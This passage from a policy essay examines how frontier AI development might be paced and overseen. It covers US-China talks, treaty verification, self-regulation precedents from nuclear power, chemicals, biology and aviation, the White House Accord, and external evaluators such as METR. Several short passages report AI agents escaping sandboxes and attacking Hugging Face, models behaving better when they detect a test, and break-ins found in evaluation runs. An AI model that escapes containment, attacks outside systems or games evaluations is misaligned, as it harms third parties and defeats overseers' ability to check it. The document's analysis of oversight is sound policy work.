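Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China suspects the calls for a slowdown are meant to stop it from catching up. Amodei's plan gives some grounds for that suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, besides pacing, he wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against copying American models by training on their answers.

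*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races will prioritize avoiding rules that would slow its own developers and trying to slow its competitors. Amodei rejects the first priority but keeps the second. An official in Beijing could reasonably see his position as a more careful way of racing. The paper also argues that racing doesn't serve even the racing country's own interests, which might persuade governments that care little about the rest of the world.

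Some Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. These promises cover areas such as testing and security, and American companies would find them as hard to check as Chinese companies would find Anthropic's.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

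TAG24 reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI at their meeting in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and China's calls the dialogue a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

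The differences in substance could matter more. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it covers, or what each side must share. As of early December, neither government appears to have published results from a November round.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and assign the work to technical staff. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the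 modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

Even a working channel would not slow AI development directly, but it could help indirectly by preventing one country from mistaking an accident for an attack and giving officials practice at sharing sensitive facts. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick admission might prevent retaliation.

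### Amodei's ladder and how to check each step

The Los Angeles Times describes several possible agreements between governments, which Amodei ranked by difficulty. The table adds what each side would need to check.

| Agreement, from easiest to hardest | What each side would need to check |
|---|---|
| A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Whether released models refuse to help, and whether the other government runs a secret programme |
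| Safety tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Whether each model passed before its launch |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Which models do research inside each developer |
| Full pacing or a pause | How much computing power goes into training, and where |

Amodei likens the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage. But missiles were easier to check. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and inspectors visited missile bases under a 1987 treaty. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and help estimate its power supply, but they can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing the next model.

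The political order of the ladder therefore differs from the order of difficulty for inspectors. A speed limit on self-improvement may be easier to negotiate than a cap on all training, yet harder to verify. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a limit on large training runs:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
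2. The chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training.
3. The developer keeps a log of the training run, and inspectors repeat small parts of it to see whether it matches those records.

Only a few factories make advanced chips, so the first step is realistic, although chips already sold would be hard to find. The method would not reveal how a developer uses a model after training it. To enforce a 90-day wait, inspectors would need to know what the model was doing inside the company, and neither government is likely to share that with a rival's officials. The governments might accept inspectors from a neutral body, or software that confirms compliance without revealing the model.

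*IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, finds that a leader can sometimes share part of its technology in return for the laggard's restraint, even when neither side can check the other's conduct. This can work in some cases where paying the laggard would not, but it depends on the size of the leader's advantage, which sometimes must be neither too small nor too large. In AI, the United States might offer China medical or safety models if Chinese developers held back on automated research. However, Amodei and many members of Congress want the United States to share less with China.

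### What only governments can do

China's developers may strengthen the case for government, since companies can't make treaties. Only a government can offer to relax export controls, admit foreign inspectors or punish its own companies for breaking an international limit. Wiblin thinks stricter export controls would improve the American position if the United States ever wanted an AI treaty with China. They would give Washington something to trade, although they would also make China more suspicious.

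A treaty depends on the president even more than a statute does. Congress can override a veto, but it can't negotiate with China or force the president to do so. A treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. As long as Trump rejects a slowdown, the power to make treaties is of little use for achieving one. Common Dreams quotes Amodei himself as calling a stop or pause in development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

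China's rivalry with the United States makes a long delay harder to sustain under either a private agreement or a statute, but it weakens a private agreement more. Companies that agreed to wait could not be sure that a Chinese competitor would comply if it joined, and any of them could cite China as a reason to leave. A statute would at least keep American companies bound while diplomats negotiated, and Congress could let an agency shorten the delay if the American lead became dangerously small.

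A domestic law would also make an American offer more believable. Beijing has little reason to trust a promise that American developers will wait 90 days if those developers can drop the wait whenever they like. Triolo similarly argues that a government can't reliably warn another about incidents that its own companies have no duty to report. The United States has no general federal law requiring frontier developers to report such incidents. A reporting requirement would be useful even if the two governments never agreed to limit the pace of development.

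## What self-regulation did in other dangerous industries

AI developers have never kept a common safety rule for years while competing with one another, but people in other dangerous fields have tried to. American nuclear utilities, chemical companies and biologists all set rules for themselves, with very different results. In aviation, by contrast, the government made the rules and let Boeing do much of the checking. These five cases are famous, so they can't show how often self-regulation works, but they do show a good deal about how it succeeds and fails.

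| Field and main danger | Who took part | Who inspected | Penalty | What outsiders could count | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power since 1979: a meltdown | Every American utility with a reactor | An industry institute, with engineers from other utilities | Bad grades, dearer insurance, pressure on the company's board | Emergency shutdowns | A regulator that could close any plant |
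| Chemicals from 1989: leaks and pollution | 130 to 160 companies out of about 1,500 | Nobody from outside until the 2000s | Expulsion, which the trade association didn't use in the first decade | Toxic emissions | It made plants report emissions but did not run the programme |
| Genetic engineering from 1974: an escaped microbe | Molecular biologists worldwide | Fellow scientists, then university committees | Disgrace, then loss of federal funding | Published experiments | It funded most of the research and wrote guidelines |
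| Bird-flu research from 2012: a laboratory-made pandemic | About 40 researchers, then anyone seeking new federal money | Nobody, then a federal panel | Disgrace, then loss of federal funding | Published experiments | It funded much of the research |
| Aviation before 2019: a crash | Boeing | Boeing employees acting for the regulator | Loss of permission to fly | Crashes | It had full legal authority and delegated part of it |

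### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but it damaged public trust in every company that ran a reactor. A panel that President Carter had set up recommended a safety institute for the industry, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which works as follows:

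1. About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other utilities visit each plant and watch people work.
2. They grade the plant against standards that the utilities help to draft, though INPO has the final word.
3. The company's chief executive hears the criticism in person.
4. If the plant doesn't improve, INPO goes to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new managers or a shutdown.

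About 13,000 experts have taken part in these visits, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Keeping the reports confidential probably makes engineers franker with the inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking the grades.

The grades affect what a utility pays for insurance, and James Ellis, a former head of INPO, counts this among the reasons the system works. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, gives utilities another financial reason to watch one another. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay. Devanney, a blogger who has a low opinion of the government's inspectors, calls this a "suicide pact" and writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The title of the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*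 (1994), refers to the utilities' dependence on one another.

Peer pressure took time to work. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. Peer pressure could still fail after that. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO told the directors of the company running the plant that the company's recovery plan wouldn't work, and the chief executive and president soon left. INPO probably had more influence by then because the plant was closed and losing money.

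American reactors have become much safer since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one in 2000. The economists Wolak and Taylor credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, with part of the industry's relative success in managing risk. But nobody can say how large that part was, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

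Critics think the NRC relied on INPO too much. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* compares the NRC's findings with the companies' own and concludes that self-assessments can't replace the NRC's inspections. Sometimes neither industry oversight nor NRC inspections were enough. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years when workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining.

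### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Americans were already losing confidence in chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

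The code contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could do so by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual assessment of their own company, which no outsider had to check. One board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this approach, because it often limits how far competitors may go in punishing one another.

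King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used toxic emissions reports that the government had required since 1987, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year and product type, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

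Companies that polluted more than others of their kind were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year. The difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. After Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

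The companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways that the data didn't capture. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this estimate was imprecise. Its 95 percent range ran from about −0.15 to +0.01, so any benefit was probably small.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a different method to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the kind of company that joins, with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They relied on plants that became members for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. For example, if strict local rules in New Jersey make it cheaper for a company to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. They found no reduction in pollution for the average plant. In several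 versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been outside the programme, an increase larger than the reduction the industry normally made in a year.

Two studies with different methods found that the early version of Responsible Care did not cut pollution, though the program may have improved other things, such as emergency planning, and its managers later required outside audits. This is the best measured of the five cases, and it is a reason to doubt AI companies' safety frameworks. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer also sets its own thresholds, so it could follow its framework faithfully and still take more risk than it did the year before.

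### The moratorium on genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different species. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. On 26 July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Many researchers protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

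Seven months later, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most agreed to resume the work under strict precautions and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter.

The guidelines required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Anthropic loosely modelled the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on similar rules for biological laboratories.

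Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA research, though the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance. The NIH funded most of the work and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Experience soon suggested that the danger was minimal, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines. The moratorium shows that scientists can stop for a short time, but since the danger was probably minimal anyway, it isn't evidence that their precautions prevented a disaster.

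Commercial pressure was already growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, and one of the technique's inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976. The next year, researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work. Scientists kept the 1974 moratorium when few of them could do the experiments and hardly anyone could sell the results, conditions very different from those in frontier AI today.

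### Two pauses in virology

By 2012, two teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That January, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted until January 2013, when 40 of them, who wanted to do the experiments themselves, decided it was safe to resume. The United States had not yet finished its new funding rules. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quotes the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who called the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits.

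Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin both signed the letter ending the pause, but neither could immediately restart work that depended on American government money. Fouchier planned to resume some of his work within weeks, but only the part that the NIH didn't fund. Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It encouraged, but did not require, researchers with other funding to stop, and it let agency heads exempt urgent work (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022).

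When officials paused funding for gain-of-function research, they expected to have a new policy in less than a year. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) records that they lifted the pause after 38 months, in December 2017, when a new review process was ready. The 2012 pause, planned for 60 days, had also lasted six times as long as planned. Supporters of a 90-day wait for AI have reason to worry that it would overrun too. A fixed end date would help if an agency had to give public reasons for every extension.

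The review process that followed covered few projects; ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four. Critics argued that both the pause and the reviews should have covered an NIH-funded study of bat coronaviruses with scientists in Wuhan, but the NIH maintained that the study did not meet the definition for either. The rules depended on what someone could reasonably expect an experiment to produce. A rule for AI models that "advance the frontier" would lead to similar arguments, probably with more money at stake.

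### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* explains how the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees carry out checks on its behalf. These employees usually know more about the aircraft than officials do, and people give the same reason for letting AI companies set their own pace.

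The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people.

An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA weren't independent enough of the company. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, although federal guidelines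 assume a response within four seconds, but it didn't tell the FAA and no rule required it to.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames production pressure at Boeing and regulatory capture at the FAA for the aircraft's two fatal crashes. It also notes that both organisations maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules. An AI law could fail in the same way if developers tested their own models and an agency with too few experts approved the results. Delegating safety checks to manufacturers can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA has done so for decades while flying has become far safer. The danger is greatest when a product changes in ways that only the company understands, which happens more often in AI than in aviation.

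Public regulation did have one advantage after the second crash. The FAA had the power to ground every MAX in the United States, and it did so for 20 months (Shepardson, 2021). Congress then changed the law on certification. If Boeing had answered only to an association of aircraft makers, its rivals could have criticised it but not stopped airlines from flying its planes.

### The conditions for success

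INPO and the DNA moratorium worked better than Responsible Care, probably in part because they involved few participants, a shared reputation, a credible regulator behind them, conduct that others could observe, and no large prize for being first. Five cases are too few to prove that any of these conditions is essential, and only INPO has been a lasting success.

Of the conditions that favor self-regulation, frontier AI best meets that of having few companies. INPO had 27 members when the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described it, and even fewer companies train the most capable models. Their chief executives could all meet around one table, and each would quickly notice if another stayed away. But a small group can also conspire more easily, as the carmakers did over pollution controls. The group may also grow if more companies learn to train such models cheaply.

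AI companies only partly share a reputation. Voters who restricted data centres in November hurt careful and careless developers alike. But if OpenAI has an accident, its customers can switch to Claude, so Anthropic might gain. A utility in Ohio, by contrast, won no customers when a reactor in Pennsylvania failed. King and Lenox add that an industry can protect its reputation by changing what people think, without making anything safer.

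Congress could strengthen the common interest by copying the Price-Anderson Act. Suppose five developers had to split equally any damages the responsible company couldn't pay. An accident that left $50 billion unpaid would cost each of them $10 billion, so each would have a strong reason to inspect the others. Like other forms of liability, the scheme would work for large accidents but not for human extinction.

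The most important missing condition is a regulator with real power. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The two still work together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). After the 2010 BP oil spill, a presidential commission considered a version of INPO for offshore drilling, and its co-chairman said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

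With no government oversight, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would resemble INPO without the NRC. It could become more useful if Congress created a regulator, because it could then report developers that ignored its warnings. It would also need to stay out of politics. INPO works only on nuclear safety and leaves lobbying to others, whereas the association behind Responsible Care existed partly to protect its members from regulation.

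Outsiders can observe much less of what AI companies do than of what happens at reactors or chemical plants. When a reactor shuts down, it stops supplying electricity and the NRC finds out. Chemical pollution is easier to hide, and King and Lenox could measure it only because the law made plants report it. An AI developer can use a new model to design its successor without anyone outside the company knowing. This could be easier to check than a chemical plant, since computers can log every experiment, but only if someone independent is allowed to read the logs. Without compulsory reports, nobody may be able to tell whether an AI version of Responsible Care is working.

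Frontier AI compares worst with these earlier cases in how much it rewards being first. Most American utilities had local monopolies in the 1980s, so they could share a better safety procedure without losing customers. Berg's colleagues competed for discoveries, but a few months' delay did them little harm if everyone waited. Homeland Security Newswire contrasts such scientists with commercial rivals, who "rarely hold back", and likens the race into AI to a gold rush. If automated research makes an early lead permanent, AI companies will have even more reason to hurry than Boeing had when it was chasing Airbus.

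A statute could create the regulator and require the reports. The record of these industries therefore supports having a private standards body alongside public law. A private body that replaced public law would lack most of the conditions that helped INPO.

### Learning from accidents

The comparison with AI fails most seriously over accidents. Even Bhopal left survivors who could investigate and write new rules, but extinction would not.

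A good safety record is also poor evidence against a rare catastrophe. If developers trained 100 frontier models without one, they could be 95 percent confident only that the risk per model was below about 3 percent. With a 3 percent risk, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Showing that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 models. Even this assumes that every model is equally dangerous, but each generation is more capable than the last.

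Biologists could test weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and relax the rules as the results came in. AI models are harder to test, because a model may escape its sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did, or behave better when it detects a test.

Developers can still learn a great deal from small accidents. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, and utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations nine months later. The AI companies are moving at a similar pace, hoping to launch their standards body within about eight months of the Hugging Face attack. They could also copy aviation's near-miss reporting system, which since 1976 has let pilots report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment.

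After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. Despite this warning, the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

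## To whom each arrangement answers

After the second 737 MAX crash, members of Congress could demand the FAA's documents, publish their findings and change the law. Nobody outside Anthropic has that kind of power over its 14-day wait. For ordinary statutes, many supporters of public law are mostly right that laws are transparent and accountable and private agreements are neither. But a government can also set the pace in ways that give the public little more say than a company would.

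Five checks make the comparison more precise:

1. The decision-makers publish the rule and their reasons for it.
2. People whom the rule affects can object before it takes effect, and get an answer.
3. Someone independent can inspect whether developers comply.
4. A court can strike down the rule or order someone to obey it.
5. The people affected can remove those who made the decision.

| Check | Unilateral commitment | Private agreement | White House Accord | Statute with an agency | Executive order on national security grounds |
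|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published terms and reasons | If the company chooses | If the members choose | Terms yes, reasons briefly | Yes | The order usually, the reasons often not |
| Hearing | No | No | No | Yes, except in emergencies | Rarely |
| Independent inspection | By evaluators the company admits | By inspectors the members accept | By an auditor the company picks | By officials who can compel access, if Congress lets them | By officials, mostly out of public view |
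| Review by a court | Very little | Mainly for harm to competition | Very little | Yes | Limited |
| Removal | By owners or directors | By each member's owners or directors | Voters can replace the president but not the executives | Voters can replace legislators and the president | Voters can replace the president |

Even a company's owners may be unable to remove the person who sets its pace. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board, but the trustees pick their own successors.

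A statute provides the most accountability, though the faster an agency acts, the less chance people have to be heard. An agency must normally publish a draft rule, take comments and answer the important ones, but it can skip these steps in an emergency, as the FAA did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

Court review also favours developers. A company forced to wait 90 days loses money, so it can easily sue to shorten the wait. A citizen who thinks 90 days is too short has to show a federal court a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a small risk shared by everyone may not count. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue the federal government for failing to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because it was a state. Congress could authorise states and citizens to sue over a pace rule they consider too weak, but it couldn't remove the constitutional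 requirement of an injury. Without that authorisation, lawsuits would tend to make the rule more lenient.

An executive order on national security grounds is much less accountable than a statute. When the White House banned two of Anthropic's models in June, it relied on export-control law, which exempts officials from the usual duty to take comments and from most of the court review that other agencies face. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills. But a company would have to bring the case, and voters who disliked the order would have to wait for an election that would also turn on many other issues. If the president were in his second term, they could vote only against his party.

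### What the White House Accord commits anyone to

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD came to the meeting but didn't sign.

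The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets faults fixed
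- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure somebody acts on them

None of this limits the pace. A company could honour every line and still train new models as fast as its chips allowed.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a testing method. Each company picks its own auditor, and the companies will meet to work out standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies concede that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

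Nobody can enforce the accord as a contract, although Trump calls it "morally binding". A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and investors can sue over false statements, so a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would risk legal action. A vague promise such as "robust internal controls" would be much harder to enforce this way.

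The accord has so far produced mostly plans. As of early December, the deadlines for hiring auditors and for the oversight committee's first meeting had not arrived. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do. In October, Anthropic cited the accord when it announced its arrangements with outside evaluators, but Amodei had promised to bring them in 17 days before he signed the accord, so the accord didn't prompt that promise.

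The accord is private governance, even though the president's signature makes it look public, because the companies choose the inspector and write the standards, and no official can punish a breach. The signature could do harm if it leads voters to believe that the government is supervising the companies. Congress could turn the accord into public governance by enacting the four layers, and federal agencies could partly do so on their own by refusing to buy models from a company without an outside auditor.

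### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Amodei's September promise, which Karpf quotes in full, went further than the accord. Evaluators would have lasting access and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

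Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in private, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and had not asked to approve whole reports. Anthropic seemed more flexible by 8 October.

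It announced the outcome a week later. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less:

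| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluators reported at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Highest | Like an employee's | Similar to the middle level | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is also at an early stage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, is in early discussions about becoming an evaluator.

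METR's work already bears on the pace of development. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with automated research, the activity that a waiting period would restrict. METR also has experience with redactions. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged the company's cuts against a list of criteria. Readers can't see the missing passages, but they can learn whether an outsider thought Anthropic had good reason to remove them. The ban on seeing architecture is more of a problem, because a change in architecture can make models more capable without extra computing power, and an evaluator trying to explain a sudden jump in capability would want to know about that change.

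An evaluator can also hold back without anyone ordering it to. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted some of their report. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They would not have had that worry if they had held a legal right of access.

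"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he would rather have them there than not. Anthropic went through 141,000 evaluation runs to find its three break-ins. At ten minutes per run, six people would need almost two years of full-time work to read that many, so they would have to rely on samples and AI tools, perhaps including the models they were there to check. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and called the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight" people had been asking for.

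### The comparison with bank supervisors

Day to day, an embedded evaluator works much like the supervisors at a large American bank, who also have desks on site, read internal documents and question staff. But a bank can't choose its supervisors or dismiss them, and obstructing them can be a crime. If they find something wrong, the regulator can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove its executives. Anthropic chose METR, and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement.

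Who pays for oversight matters less than whether they can withhold the money. Fees from banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises most of the largest American banks, but the fees are compulsory, and a bank that dislikes a finding can't withhold them.

METR will publish its assessments, whereas American bank examinations are confidential. If METR reported that Anthropic had used a new model for research on the third day of its 14-day wait, customers, staff, investors and legislators would find out, and Anthropic would have to explain itself. That publicity is a penalty for a company that recruits on its reputation for safety, but it would probably have less effect on a company that didn't claim such a reputation.

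A regulator's powers also achieve nothing if it doesn't use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

### Who knows whom, and who pays

The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because he thinks METR is too close to the company. The American Conservative makes a similar charge. Only some of the ties between METR and Anthropic are well documented.

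| Alleged tie | First-hand evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff have friends at AI companies and share a research centre with some of their employees | METR disclosed both facts in one of its own reports | Confirmed |
| METR uses the companies' models free of charge | METR discloses this, and says it takes no payment from them | Confirmed |
| Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the organisation METR grew out of, and its main donors invested in Anthropic | Open Philanthropy's grant records list that organisation, and Anthropic's 2021 funding announcement names the donor Dustin Moskovitz | Confirmed, but the grants came before METR became independent |
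| Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president | Karnofsky has disclosed the marriage himself | Confirmed, though it gives him no authority over METR |
| METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed, on the understanding that the money would reach METR | Gyges infers the understanding and concedes he can't prove it | Unproven |
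| Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years | The figure comes from The American Conservative | Unconfirmed |

Of the two critics, The American Conservative describes Open Philanthropy as one of METR's current funders, while Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut ties with it. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If that sum includes the RAND money, the RAND money makes up about a seventh of it.

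METR's defenders can point out that it published the facts critics now use against it, and even Gyges praises this candour. METR can't test a model without using it, although Gyges is right that free use worth millions of dollars is a benefit. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and most of them have worked or studied together, so a ban on all personal ties might leave nobody to do the job.

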